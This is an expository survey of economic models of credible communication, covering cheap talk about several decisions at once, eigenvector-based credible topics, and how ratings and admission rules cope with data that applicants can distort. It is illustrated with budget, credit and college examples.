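The best-and-worst result extends beyond normal states to elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipses of the same shape. In *Self-Consistency and Principal Component Analysis*, Tarpey (1999) shows that these are the only distributions whose principal components stay self-consistent after every linear transformation. Changing the weights in a quadratic loss is equivalent to a linear transformation, so for any other distribution, some quadratic loss makes at least one of the two extreme scores not credible. Tarpey also proposes a test of whether a principal component is self-consistent and applies it to two real datasets.

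Lipnowski and Ravid do not need the state to be elliptically distributed, because they assume that the receiver can respond to a message only linearly. Credible linear scores then exist for any distribution with a finite variance, but the receiver cannot use a nonlinear response even where it would serve him better.

Normality also matters when the expert is biased. Kazıklı and colleagues consider two independent, identically distributed needs with equal weights, and an expert whose ideal budgets differ from the receiver's by fixed amounts. If she wants both budgets to be 0.1 higher, she can still credibly report the difference between the needs when they are uniformly distributed, because equal biases cancel. When she reports a difference of 0.4, the receiver sets budgets of 0.3 and 0.7. If the two biases are unequal in size and neither is zero, an informative linear score is credible only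 when the needs are normally distributed.

As in the running example, a receiver with quadratic loss needs to know only the average of the states behind a message. *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise* (2023) uses the same property. Quadratic loss also makes the states that share a nearest point on a line of actions lie on a straight line. Both properties can fail if the two products' errors count differently.

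Suppose the loss is (a₁ − θ₁)² + (a₂ − θ₂)⁴, so large errors on the second product are especially costly. Let m and t be independent normal variables with mean zero, and let the needs be

θ₁ = m + 2t³ and θ₂ = m − t.

The expert reports m, and the receiver sets both budgets equal to it. The receiver has no reason to change them, since t is as likely to be positive as negative. The expert has no reason to lie, because at an honest report the marginal effects of her report on the two losses cancel. The score m is continuous and every state is possible, yet the states with the same score lie on a curve, so the theorem does not hold for every shared loss. In the 2025 version, Bizzotto and Hancart assumed quadratic loss throughout. In the revised abstract, they describe the wider model as one with aligned preferences and state the linear-or-discrete result for quadratic loss only.

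The geometric argument for straight action sets also works in three or more dimensions, but the credible linear scores then include more than the best and the worst. For example, if three independent normal needs have variance 1 and weights of 4, 2 and 1, the expert can credibly report any one of them, with expected losses of 3, 5 and 6 respectively. Reporting the need with a weight of 2 falls between the best and worst linear scores, but neither side can gain from a small adjustment.

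## Credible summaries when priorities differ

In Bizzotto and Hancart's model, the expert and receiver have the same priorities. Lipnowski and Ravid let the priorities differ, as they do for the owner and manager, who agree on what every budget should be but care about different errors. What the manager can credibly report depends on her own priorities and on how the right budgets vary together, but not on the owner's priorities.

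### One number about two products

As before, θ₁ and θ₂ are the right budgets, measured from their averages, and they are independent with a variance of 1. The owner's errors are e₁ = a₁ − θ₁ and e₂ = a₂ − θ₂. He cares mostly about the first product, and his loss is 98e₁² + 2e₂². The manager's loss is

3e₁² + 2e₁e₂ + 3e₂² = 2(e₁ + e₂)² + (e₁ − e₂)².

The right-hand side separates her concerns into the total budget and the difference between the two budgets, with more weight on the total. She loses 8 if the owner overspends by 1 on both products, but only 4 if he overspends by 1 on one and underspends by 1 on the other.

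Suppose the expert agrees to report θ₁, and the decision maker agrees to set the first budget to her figure and leave the second at its average. She then does best to report θ₁ + θ₂/3, using the first budget to bring the total closer to what she wants.

Once the owner notices, he reads her report as a weighted sum and splits the money 3 to 1 between the products. She then prefers to report a sum with weights of 5 to 3, and after he adjusts again, one with weights of 9 to 7. The weights approach equality, so her report approaches the total.

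The total is credible because the owner learns nothing from it about the difference, so he splits the money equally. The manager can then change only the total, and she wants it to be right. The difference is credible for the same reason, although a slightly reweighted version of it would move towards the total as the owner and manager adjusted to each other.

The table shows how much each report would reduce expected losses if the manager were honest. Without advice, the owner loses 100 on average and the manager loses 6.

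| Report | Credible? | Owner's gain | Manager's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Yes | 50 | 4 |
| Difference | Yes | 50 | 2 |
| First product | No | 98 | 3 |
| Second product | No | 2 | 3 |

A manager with his own priorities could credibly report either product's budget, and he would gain 98 from one report and 2 from the other. Either report leaves the same average squared error on each product, so the owner gains 50 whichever one the manager gives.

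### The two equilibrium conditions

In the general model there are n budgets, and the expert sends a message m made up of k numbers, where k is smaller than n. If e is the list of errors, the expert's loss is eᵀSe and the receiver's is eᵀRe. The matrices S and R contain their weights, and any error costs both of them something. In the example, S has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and R has rows (98, 0) and (0, 2). The receiver responds according to a matrix D, which turns the message into the action Dm. An equilibrium has to meet two conditions:

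1. In every state, the expert's message minimises her loss, given D.
2. D minimises the receiver's expected loss, given how she reports.

Neither side can commit.

Because the receiver responds linearly, doubling the message doubles every adjustment he makes. This rules out reports that give only a range, and codes that pack two budgets into the digits of one number. He also has to decide what the numbers mean before he hears them, so the expert cannot tell him that a different topic has become urgent. If the state has a normal distribution, or any other elliptical distribution, and the expert's report is linear, the receiver does no worse by responding linearly, because his best estimate of the state is linear in the report.

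The receiver must also use all k numbers. This rules out equilibria in which he ignores some of them and the expert therefore leaves them uninformative. Lipnowski and Ravid argue that such equilibria are fragile. If the expert thinks there is any chance that the receiver is bound to use every number, the receiver uses them all in every equilibrium, even when he is free not to.

### Which topics are credible

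The central result is about dividing the decision into n topics, each a weighted sum of the budgets. The topics must be uncorrelated, and the expert must value them separately, meaning that her loss is a weighted sum of the squared errors on each topic. She can then credibly report any k of the topics, and the receiver accepts her figures and leaves the other topics at their averages. Every equilibrium is equivalent to one of this kind.

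If an unreported topic were correlated with a reported one, the receiver would use the report to estimate both. If the expert did not value the two topics separately, she would distort the report to make up for his errors on the topic she could not mention, as the manager did with the first product.

These topics come from the eigenvectors of a matrix. Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes its direction. The manager's matrix S, for example, turns (1, 0) into (3, 1). An eigenvector keeps its direction, apart from a possible reversal, and changes only in length. S turns (1, 1) into (4, 4) and (1, −1) into (2, −2), so (1, 1) and (1, −1) are eigenvectors, and the factors 4 and 2 are their eigenvalues. The first eigenvector corresponds to the total and the second to the difference, and each eigenvalue equals the manager's gain from reporting that topic.

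Eigenvectors matter here because S times the error is, up to a factor of 2, the rate at which the manager's loss rises as each budget rises. When the owner gets the total right, the remaining error is a multiple of (1, −1), and so is S times that error. The manager would therefore gain if he moved money from one product to the other, but not if he changed the total, which is all her report can affect. When he gets the first budget right and leaves the second at its average, the remaining error is (0, −θ₂). S times this error is (−θ₂, −3θ₂), so if the second product needs extra money, she also gains from a higher first budget.

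If the right budgets are correlated or have unequal variances, let V be their covariance matrix and √V the symmetric matrix whose square is V. The state can then be written as √V z, where the components of z are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. In these units the expert's loss matrix becomes

√V S √V,

and its eigenvectors give the credible topics. If the eigenvalues all differ, there is only one such set of n topics. With five products and two numbers, the expert could then choose her pair of topics in ten ways. The two credible linear scores for normal states in the shared-interest case are what this formula gives for two budgets, one number and S = R.

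The receiver's weights do not appear in the formula because he wants the best estimate of every budget, whatever his priorities. He receives few numbers, but he can adjust all the budgets in response, so he never has to sacrifice accuracy on one product to improve it on another. For example, the best linear estimate of the first budget is the same whether he gives errors in it a weight of 98 or 2.

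### When one topic predicts another

In Lipnowski and Ravid's second example, a school board must decide on the curriculum and on teacher staffing, and the head of the teachers' union knows the best choice for each. The two best choices are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation ρ between 0 and 1. The board weights curriculum errors by 98 and staffing errors by 2. The union head weights staffing errors by 100 and puts almost no weight on the curriculum.

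The expert can credibly report the right staffing level, θ₂. The board adopts it and also adjusts the curriculum by ρθ₂, its best estimate of the change needed. The board gains 2 + 98ρ².

The expert cannot credibly report θ₁, the right curriculum, because the board would also set staffing at ρ times her figure. She would then report θ₂/ρ to get θ₂, the staffing she wants. But she can report θ₁ − ρθ₂, the part of the curriculum decision that staffing does not predict. The board learns nothing about staffing from this figure, so it changes only the curriculum, and she has almost nothing to gain by lying. The board gains 98(1 − ρ²).

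With a correlation of 0.5, the board gains 26.5 from the staffing report and 73.5 from the adjusted curriculum report. With a correlation of 0.8, it gains about 65 from the staffing report and 35 from the curriculum report. Once the correlation exceeds about 0.7, the board gains more from the staffing report, even though it cares far more about the curriculum.

### Which expert to consult

The receiver's gain from any credible report is a weighted average of the numbers in his own list of priorities. The weight on each topic is the share of its variance that the report explains (R²). In the budget example, the total explains half the variance of each product's budget, so the owner gains 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 2 = 50.

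The expert's n topics together reveal the whole state, so their values to the receiver always add up to the same total, which is 100 in the budget example. If one of a manager's credible topics is more useful to the owner, another must therefore be less useful. For a manager who can credibly report either 3θ₁ + θ₂ or θ₁ − 3θ₂, the first is worth 88.4 to the owner and the second 11.6. If the manager has the same priorities as the owner, the two values are 98 and 2.

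The owner should choose the manager who shares his priorities if he expects the more useful of the two reports. If he fears the less useful one, the original manager is safer, because he gains 50 whichever she reports. Lipnowski and Ravid extend this to any number of topics. They compare experts across all receivers who divide the decision in a given way, whatever their weights. If one expert's best equilibrium is at least as good as another's for every such receiver, her worst equilibrium is no better than the other's for any of them.

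This comparison depends on how the two sides divide the decision, and they need not rank the topics in the same order. A manager with weights of 2 and 98, the reverse of the owner's, could also credibly report either product's budget. The owner's best and worst outcomes would be the same as with a manager who shared his weights, although the manager with reversed weights would prefer to talk about the second product.

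The trade-off can disappear for particular weights when k is not half of n. Suppose there is a third, independent product to which the owner and both managers give a weight of 1,000, and the owner still hears one number. The original manager's topics are now worth 50, 50 and 1,000 to him, while those of the manager who shares his priorities are worth 98, 2 and 1,000. The best outcome is the same with either manager, but the worst outcome is better with the original one, because she combines his moderately important product with his least important one and so has no trivial topic to talk about.

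### How much to listen

Suppose the owner of the two-product firm can choose in advance how many numbers to hear, and each one takes time. If he expects to hear about the most useful topics, he adds them in order of value until the next is not worth the time. If he expects the least useful ones, each additional number is worth more than the one before, so he listens either to everything or to nothing. He listens to everything only if the average value of a topic, which is 50 for every manager, justifies the time each number takes.

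| Cost per number | Manager | Most useful topics first | Least useful topics first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Original | Hears 2, net gain 50 | Hears 2, net gain 50 |
| 25 | Shares his priorities | Hears 1, net gain 73 | Hears 2, net gain 50 |
| 60 | Original | Hears 0 | Hears 0 |
| 60 | Shares his priorities | Hears 1, net gain 38 | Hears 0 |

When listening takes little effort, an owner who expects to hear about the useful topics listens less to the manager who shares his priorities, because he can skip what does not interest him. When listening takes a lot of effort, he listens to that manager and ignores the original one.

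### What a promise would add

As in the shared-interest case with normal states, being able to commit to a linear reporting rule would only let a manager choose among the equilibria. Her preferred rule reports the k topics with the largest eigenvalues, and it is credible even without commitment.

The receiver, by contrast, gains from commitment for almost all combinations of priorities. The owner could promise to use the manager's figure only for the first product's budget and leave the second budget at its average. She would still report θ₁ + θ₂/3, but his gain would rise from 50 to about 87. Without the promise, he would set the first budget slightly below her figure and use the figure to adjust the second budget too.

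The owner can do better by promising to cut the second budget by a third of any increase he gives the first. When the second product needs money, asking for a larger first budget then improves the total but worsens the second product's shortage. With this manager's weights the two effects cancel, so she reports θ₁ exactly and the owner gains about 97.8. This promise is also hard to keep, because once he knows θ₁ he has no reason to touch the second budget.

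### Earlier work on advice about several things

*Smooth, strategic communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2014) also studies people who disagree about how much each piece of news matters, but its receiver makes a single decision. Suppose a politician setting a tax rate asks an expert about the cost of public debt and the effect on employment. Let s₁ and s₂ be the expert's estimates of these two considerations, each averaging zero. The expert would choose 2s₁ + s₂, and the politician would choose s₁ + 2s₂.

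If the estimates are independent and vary equally, a one-point rise in her recommended rate raises his ideal rate by only 0.8 points on average. He therefore discounts her advice, and she has a reason to exaggerate. But if she studies employment more closely, so that s₂ has twice the variance of s₁, his ideal rises one for one with her recommendation. He can then adopt it unchanged, as long as he does not ask for s₁ and s₂ separately, because she would misstate them to get the rate she prefers. Deimen and Szalay show that a politician who picks the best available adviser gets one who chooses to collect information in this balanced way.

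Most earlier models gave the expert a constant bias. This bias prevents her from reporting a one-dimensional state exactly, but she may be able to report something truthfully when the state has more dimensions. *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* (2015) covers the simplest case, in which she has no bias on one dimension and can report it in full. With equal biases and equal weights, the expert and the decision maker also agree about the difference between the budgets.

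Levy and Razin point out in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that this agreement is easily upset. Suppose the right budgets are independent and normal, with a variance of 4 for the first product and 1 for the second. An owner who learns that the difference is one unit higher than expected raises the first budget by 0.8 and lowers the second by only 0.2, because the first is more uncertain. The total rises by 0.6, so a manager who wants more money overall will exaggerate the difference. Levy and Razin prove that when the bias is large enough, informative equilibria exist only in special cases, which a small change in the distribution, the weights or the direction of the bias would eliminate.

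Rankings are one way to avoid this. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) gives the example of a professor who would overstate every student's ability but can still say credibly which student is better. Suppose the budgets two products need are independent, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the manager says only which product needs more. The owner gives that product 2/3 and the other 1/3. The total is 1 in either order, so a manager with the same bias on each product gains nothing by reversing the ranking, however large the bias. With a weight of 1 on each product, the ranking lowers the owner's expected loss from 0.167 to 0.111. Reporting the exact difference truthfully would lower it to 0.083. As the number of similar products grows, a complete ranking reveals almost everything the manager knows.

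Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that such comparisons can remain credible when the issues differ slightly. This is compatible with Levy and Razin's result. For a given bias, the ranking can still be informative if the issues differ a little, but for given differences between the issues, a large enough bias usually makes the ranking useless. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh 2010) shows that an expert can always make credible comparative statements if her preferences over actions do not depend on the state.

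A second expert can remove the difficulty altogether. In Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (1999), two experts know a two-dimensional state. Suppose one is biased only about the first budget and the other only about the second. The receiver believes each expert about the budget on which she is unbiased. Neither can change his estimate of the other budget, because he takes that estimate from her colleague, so both are honest and he learns the whole state. When the biases point in other directions, he can redefine the dimensions so that each expert influences him only along a line on which she agrees with him. This works for biases of any size, provided they do not lie along the same line, but both experts must know the state, apart from rare mistakes.

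Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested this idea in a laboratory experiment with four possible states. Receivers generally identified the true state more often with two senders than with one. Senders followed the predicted strategy significantly more often when each could make a recommendation on only one dimension, and receivers then almost always did as recommended.

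### Adding a constant bias

Lipnowski and Ravid also consider an expert who has different priorities and a constant bias. Her topics are the same as before, but she can credibly report only those on which her bias is zero. If the manager in the budget example wants 0.1 more for each product, the biases cancel in the difference, so she can credibly report the difference but not the total. If she wants 0.1 more for the first product and 0.1 less for the second, she can credibly report only the total. If she wants 0.1 more for the first product and agrees about the second, her bias is 0.1 on both topics and she can credibly report neither.

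With equal weights, she would have more freedom. If the right budgets are also independent and have equal variances, every direction is an eigenvector, so she can always find a topic on which her bias is zero. In that last case, the topic would be the second product's budget. For normally distributed budgets, Kazıklı and colleagues show that an expert with equal weights can report all but one of n dimensions exactly. If her bias is the same for every product, the loss from the missing dimension, averaged over all n dimensions, becomes negligible as n grows.

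Correlation or unequal variances restrict her again, even if her weights are equal. Let b₁ and b₂ be her biases, σ₁² and σ₂² the variances, and c the covariance. For two normal budgets, Kazıklı and colleagues find that a credible linear report exists if

b₁b₂(σ₂² − σ₁²) + (b₁² − b₂²)c = 0.

This equation holds exactly when the list of biases is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Lipnowski and Ravid's condition requires the same thing when the weights are equal. Most lists of biases don't meet this requirement, and no equilibrium then exists in their model, which requires the receiver to use every number.

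The failure is partly due to the restriction to linear responses. Suppose the right budgets are normally distributed and the manager wants 0.1 more for the first product only. The total of the two budgets and the difference between them are independent, and she values them separately, so she can treat the total as a one-dimensional state with a bias of 0.1. She can credibly say whether the total exceeds a cutoff about 0.28 below its average. The owner then raises the total by about 0.96 if it does and lowers it by about 1.31 if it doesn't, splitting the change equally between the products. He gains about 31, compared with 50 from an exact report by an unbiased manager.

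## Ratings built from data the expert can distort

A manager can overstate a budget without spending money or effort, but a borrower who wants a better credit rating has to spend one or the other to change the data behind it. That limits how much she will distort the data, but some borrowers can do so more easily than others, and the lender cannot tell which. Ball (2025) models how an intermediary should turn such data into a score, which here means a rating.

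### Why a sensitive decision attracts distortion

Suppose a lender wants his decision y, such as a credit limit, to equal the borrower's quality θ, and loses (y − θ)². He sees one feature of her data, x = θ + d, where d is the amount by which she has distorted it. He sets y equal to wx plus a constant. The borrower wants a higher decision whatever her quality, and her payoff is

y − d²/(2δ).

Here δ is her ability to distort the data, which only she knows. One more unit of distortion raises the decision by w and adds d/δ to her costs, so she chooses a distortion of d = wδ. Doubling the slope w therefore doubles every expert's distortion.

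The lender could subtract the distortion and recover θ exactly only if all borrowers had the same ability. With a slope of 0.68, for example, a borrower with quality 1 and ability 1 shows the same feature, 1.68, as a borrower with quality 0.32 and ability 2. The steeper the slope, the more the feature depends on ability rather than quality.

Let quality and ability be independent, each with a variance of 1. The feature then has a variance of 1 + w², and the best linear prediction of quality from it has a slope of 1/(1 + w²). A lender who cannot commit uses the best prediction, and borrowers expect him to, so the equilibrium slope satisfies

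w(1 + w²) = 1.

This gives a slope of about 0.68 and a loss of 1 − w, or about 0.32. Higher stakes make the decision less accurate. If borrowers cared twice as much about it, they would distort twice as much at any given slope, and the equilibrium slope and loss would both be 0.5.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes how a lender might reach the equilibrium by trial and error. He first estimates the relationship from undistorted data and uses a slope of 1. Borrowers respond, and his loss rises to 1, which is no better than ignoring the feature. New estimates give him slopes of 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and eventually 0.68. Competition can also lead to the equilibrium, because a lender who did not make full use of his data would be at a disadvantage to his rivals.

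### Committing to use the data less

If the lender can commit to a slope, he should take into account how borrowers will respond to it. His expected loss is

(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term arises because he reacts too little to differences in quality, and the second because differences in ability also affect his decision. The loss is smallest when 2w³ + w = 1, which gives a slope of about 0.59 and a loss of about 0.29.

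At the equilibrium slope of 0.68, the lender already makes the best use of the data he has, so lowering the slope slightly adds almost nothing to his loss from underusing them. But borrowers distort the data less as the slope falls, so the data improve at a steady rate. At a slope of 0.59, better data have reduced his loss by 0.060, and underusing them has added 0.031.

Keeping to the lower slope is difficult. Once borrowers have chosen their distortions in response to 0.59, the best prediction has a slope of 0.74, and switching to it would reduce his loss from 0.29 to 0.26. If borrowers foresaw the switch, they would distort more, and his loss at 0.74 would be 0.37. He would then revise the slope again and end up back at 0.68.

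Commitment reduces the loss by only 9 per cent in this example. Frankel and Kartik show that it can matter much more when quality and distortion ability are negatively correlated. On a sales platform, for example, the sellers of poor products may also be the most willing to buy fake reviews. In one limiting case, these sellers buy so many fake reviews that almost all products look alike, and in equilibrium the platform does about as badly as if it ignored reviews. If it instead committed to reacting half as strongly to them, it could judge quality almost perfectly.

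The advice to underuse data also assumes that the ability to distort it has no value to the receiver. But a college may value skill at preparing for tests, and want its decision to match a weighted average of aptitude and that skill. If the two are independent and the weight on the skill exceeds about 0.38, the college should commit to a steeper slope than the equilibrium one, because stronger incentives then make the scores more informative about that average.

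### How an intermediary can help

Ball's intermediary wants the lender's decisions to be accurate, but shows the lender only a score. When the score combines several features, the lender cannot tell which of them produced it. A linear score based on one feature achieves nothing, because the lender can work out the feature from the score and respond as he likes.

Suppose the lender's original feature is the unused share of the borrower's credit limit, which she can distort. The intermediary also sees the length of her credit history, which she cannot distort. This second feature equals her quality plus independent noise with variance 1. Let b₁ be the weight on credit history and b₂ the weight on unused credit. If the lender sets his decision equal to the score, she distorts her unused credit by b₂δ.

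He will do so only if the score is right on average at every level, so that a borrower who scores one point higher also has, on average, one more unit of quality. Ball calls this obedience. It requires the covariance between the score and quality to equal the variance of the score:

b₁ + b₂ = (b₁ + b₂)² + b₁² + b₂⁴.

The intermediary also adds a constant so that the average decision is right. For any score that satisfies the obedience condition, the lender's loss is 1 − (b₁ + b₂), so the best such score maximizes the total weight b₁ + b₂.

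Under full disclosure, the lender would see both features and give less weight to the noisier one. The noise has variance 1 in credit history and b₂² in unused credit, so he would choose b₁ = b₂³. He takes the distortion as given, but the intermediary accounts for the extra distortion that a higher weight would cause. Raising b₂ increases the score's variance at a rate of 4b₂³ through the distortion, and raising b₁ increases it at a rate of 2b₁ through the noise in credit history. The intermediary equates these rates, which gives b₁ = 2b₂³.

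| Arrangement | Weight on credit history | Weight on unused credit | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure, no commitment | 0.205 | 0.590 | 0.205 |
| Best linear score | 0.285 | 0.522 | 0.193 |
| Lender sees both and commits to a linear rule | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.188 |

If the lender could see both features after borrowers had responded to the best score, he would want weights of about 0.18 on credit history and 0.65 on unused credit. The score therefore overweights credit history and underweights unused credit. The lender knows this, but he sees only the weighted sum, so he cannot shift weight between the two. He could react more or less strongly to the whole score, but because the score satisfies obedience, he would gain nothing by doing so.

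The intermediary could not use the weights in the last row, because a lender who saw only the resulting score would multiply differences in it by about 1.09. Borrowers would expect this and distort their data more. For the lender to use the score without adjusting it, the intermediary must overweight one feature to offset underweighting the other. Even so, the best score provides about 70 per cent of the gain from full commitment.

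Borrowers also gain on average. The average decision is the same in all three arrangements, but the best score lowers borrowers' average distortion costs by about 22 per cent compared with full disclosure, and a committed lender lowers them by 28 per cent. Borrowers who find distortion especially easy may still prefer a more sensitive rule.

### The general weights

Suppose each feature measures quality with its own independent noise, and distortion abilities are independent across features. If quality has a variance of 1, feature j has noise variance σⱼ², and ability to distort it has variance sⱼ², then Ball's best linear weights satisfy

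λ − B = σⱼ²bⱼ + 2sⱼ²bⱼ³,

where B is the sum of the weights and λ is a number above 1 that makes the score obedient. For a lender who commits to his decision rule, λ is 1, and every weight is lower. Under full disclosure without commitment, λ is also 1 and the factor of 2 disappears.

The ratio σⱼ³/sⱼ determines which features the score overweights. It is high for noisy features that people distort to a similar extent, and low for accurate features that some people can distort much more than others. The score overweights the feature with the highest ratio and underweights the one with the lowest. The best linear score is strictly better than full disclosure unless the ratio is the same for every feature, in which case they are equally good.

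The improvement can be very small. The credit example is extreme because one feature has no distortion and the other has no noise. In Ball's own example, two features are equally noisy (σ = 1), and the standard deviation of distortion ability is 1 for the first feature and 2 for the second. The best linear score lowers the lender's loss from 0.3770 to 0.3764, and full commitment lowers it to 0.3747. Even without distortion, the loss would be 0.3333.

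Randomising the weights would not help, because borrowers in this model care only about the expected decision. Noise in the score would make decisions less accurate without discouraging distortion. Ball proves that no random score whose average is linear in the features does better than the best linear score.

### Yes-or-no decisions and random approval

Linear rules suit a credit limit better than a yes-or-no decision, because a probability of approval must stay between 0 and 1. *Score-based mechanisms* considers nonlinear and random rules for such decisions. Suppose a college wants to admit applicants whose natural score, the one they would submit without falsifying, is above zero. Natural scores are equally likely to lie anywhere between −2 and 1, and admitting an applicant with natural score t is worth t to the college. Admission adds 1 to her payoff, and each unit by which she raises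 her score subtracts 2/3.

Everyone here finds falsification equally easy, and the college knows how easy it is. But submitted scores cannot exceed 1, and even a bar of 1 attracts everyone with a natural score above −0.5. If falsification were harder, the college could set a bar that sorted applicants perfectly, as the department head did with his engineers. The college can keep out applicants with natural scores below zero by admitting only some of those who submit a 1, but it then also turns away good ones.

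The best rule admits everyone who submits a score of 1, and admits an applicant who submits a score t between −0.5 and 0 with probability (t + 0.5)/1.5. An applicant with a natural score of −0.2 would have to spend 0.8 to reach 1 and be admitted for certain, which would leave her with a net gain of 0.2. Submitting her true score gives her a 0.2 chance of admission, so she is just as well off, and the college admits her less often.

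| Rule | College's gain, as a share of perfect sorting | Applicants' average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Admit every score of 1 | 75% | 0.25 |
| Admit two thirds of those who submit a 1 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Best rule with falsification | 97% | 0.25 |
| Best rule without falsification | 81% | 0.33 |

The college does not have to promise to follow this lottery if a testing body runs it and reports only a pass or a fail. Applicants who pass are worth admitting on average, and everyone who fails has a natural score below zero, so the college wants to follow the result. As in Ball's model, withholding detail from the receiver makes the arrangement credible.

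The college can sometimes do better by using what applicants say as well as their scores. In an example adapted from *Score-based mechanisms*, a college wants low-scoring applicants who like football but not other low scorers. The burden of falsifying a high score equals the value of admission. If the college admits only high scores, football fans with low scores falsify and are no better off than if it had rejected them. The college could instead admit every low scorer who says she likes football, but with probability 3/4 require her to produce a high score. Other low scorers could make the same claim and gain 1/4 of the value of admission on average, so the college admits them with probability 1/4 if they are honest. Admitting some of them can be worthwhile if the college's own loss rises steeply with the fans' expected burden. If the college required one particular score from each type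 of applicant, their statements would add nothing, and it could base admission on the score alone.

### The price of honest data

Under the best rule that allows falsification, nearly every applicant the college wants has to falsify her score. *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2026) studies rules that give nobody a reason to falsify. Under such a rule, the probability of admission can rise no faster than the cost of falsification, which is 2/3 per unit in the example. The best such rule raises the probability in a straight line from 0 at a score of −0.75 to 1 at a score of 0.75.

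The rule that induces honesty gives the college 81 per cent of the gain from perfect sorting, compared with 97 per cent under the best rule with falsification. But it raises the applicants' average payoff by a third and leaves none of them worse off. A college that gave their payoffs more than about a third of the weight it gave its own would prefer this rule.

Falsification can also harm people who are not applicants. Perez-Richet and Skreta cite a scandal over manipulated liver allocation in Germany, after which organ donation fell by 20 to 40 per cent. They find that honest rules are more likely to be best overall when the designer cares about such harm or about applicants' welfare, when falsification is expensive, and when scores are only weakly related to what the designer values. If falsification has increasing returns to scale, honest rules can leave the designer only slightly worse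 off and applicants much better off.

Like Frankel and Kartik's committed lender, a college that keeps applicants honest makes less use of the data than it would like to once it has seen them. It knows that an applicant who submits 0.3 is telling the truth and is worth admitting, but it rejects her 30 per cent of the time. The lender, however, can eliminate distortion only by ignoring the data. A borrower loses almost nothing from the first small distortion, so any positive slope in the lender's rule makes some distortion worthwhile. An applicant to the college loses 2/3 per unit from even the smallest falsification, so the college's rule can respond to scores and still keep everyone honest.

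### Why quadratic loss does not make the best score linear

Frankel and Kartik limit the lender to linear rules because these are simple and easy to compare, and because they match the regressions people use in practice. They acknowledge that this restriction generally matters. Ball assumes that quality, undistorted features and distortion abilities have an elliptical distribution. The best prediction from a linear score is then linear, but other kinds of equilibrium are possible.

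Under one nonlinear rule, the lender accepts only two values of a single feature, one far above the average quality and one equally far below it, and responds to any other value with a very low decision. Borrowers choose whichever value is easier to reach, which for almost all of them is the nearer one, so the lender learns whether their quality is above or below average. If all qualities within a range are equally likely, with a variance of 1 as before, his loss is close to 0.25, compared with 0.29 under the best linear rule, even with commitment.

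Ball considers these equilibria unrealistic. Borrowers would have to control the feature exactly, the lender would have to measure it without error, and nobody could refuse to take part. Almost all borrowers would also distort their data enormously, so the lender would make better decisions but leave the borrowers worse off.

Work on Gaussian signalling, which assumes a normally distributed state and quadratic losses for both sides, reaches a similar conclusion for costless messages. With one dimension and a constant bias, every informative equilibrium is quantised, so the expert reports only an interval, as in the running example. A linear payment could remove her bias, but here nobody pays her. In the one-feature credit example, by contrast, a linear equilibrium exists because each further unit of distortion costs the borrower more than the last.

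In one dimension, the receiver's actions must be at least 2b apart. With several dimensions, Kazıklı and colleagues show that the minimum distance depends on direction. If the line joining two actions makes an angle φ with the direction of the expert's bias, and b is the size of the bias, the distance must be at least

2b|cos φ|.

If two of the receiver's possible actions were too close together, the expert would prefer the one further in the direction of her bias, even in the state where the other was exactly right for the receiver. Because a linear score lets the receiver's actions vary continuously along a line, that line must be at right angles to the bias.

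Suppose again that the expert wants 0.1 more than the receiver for the first of two products only, and that both sides give equal weight to errors on the two budgets. If the right budgets are independent and normal, each with a variance of 1, she can credibly report the second budget, which leaves him with a loss of 1 from the first. If she can send a second message, she can also say whether the first budget should be above or below a cutoff 0.27 below its average. The receiver then sets that budget 0.63 above its average or 0.98 below it, and his loss falls to 0.38. There is also an equilibrium in which he ignores every message and his loss is 2.
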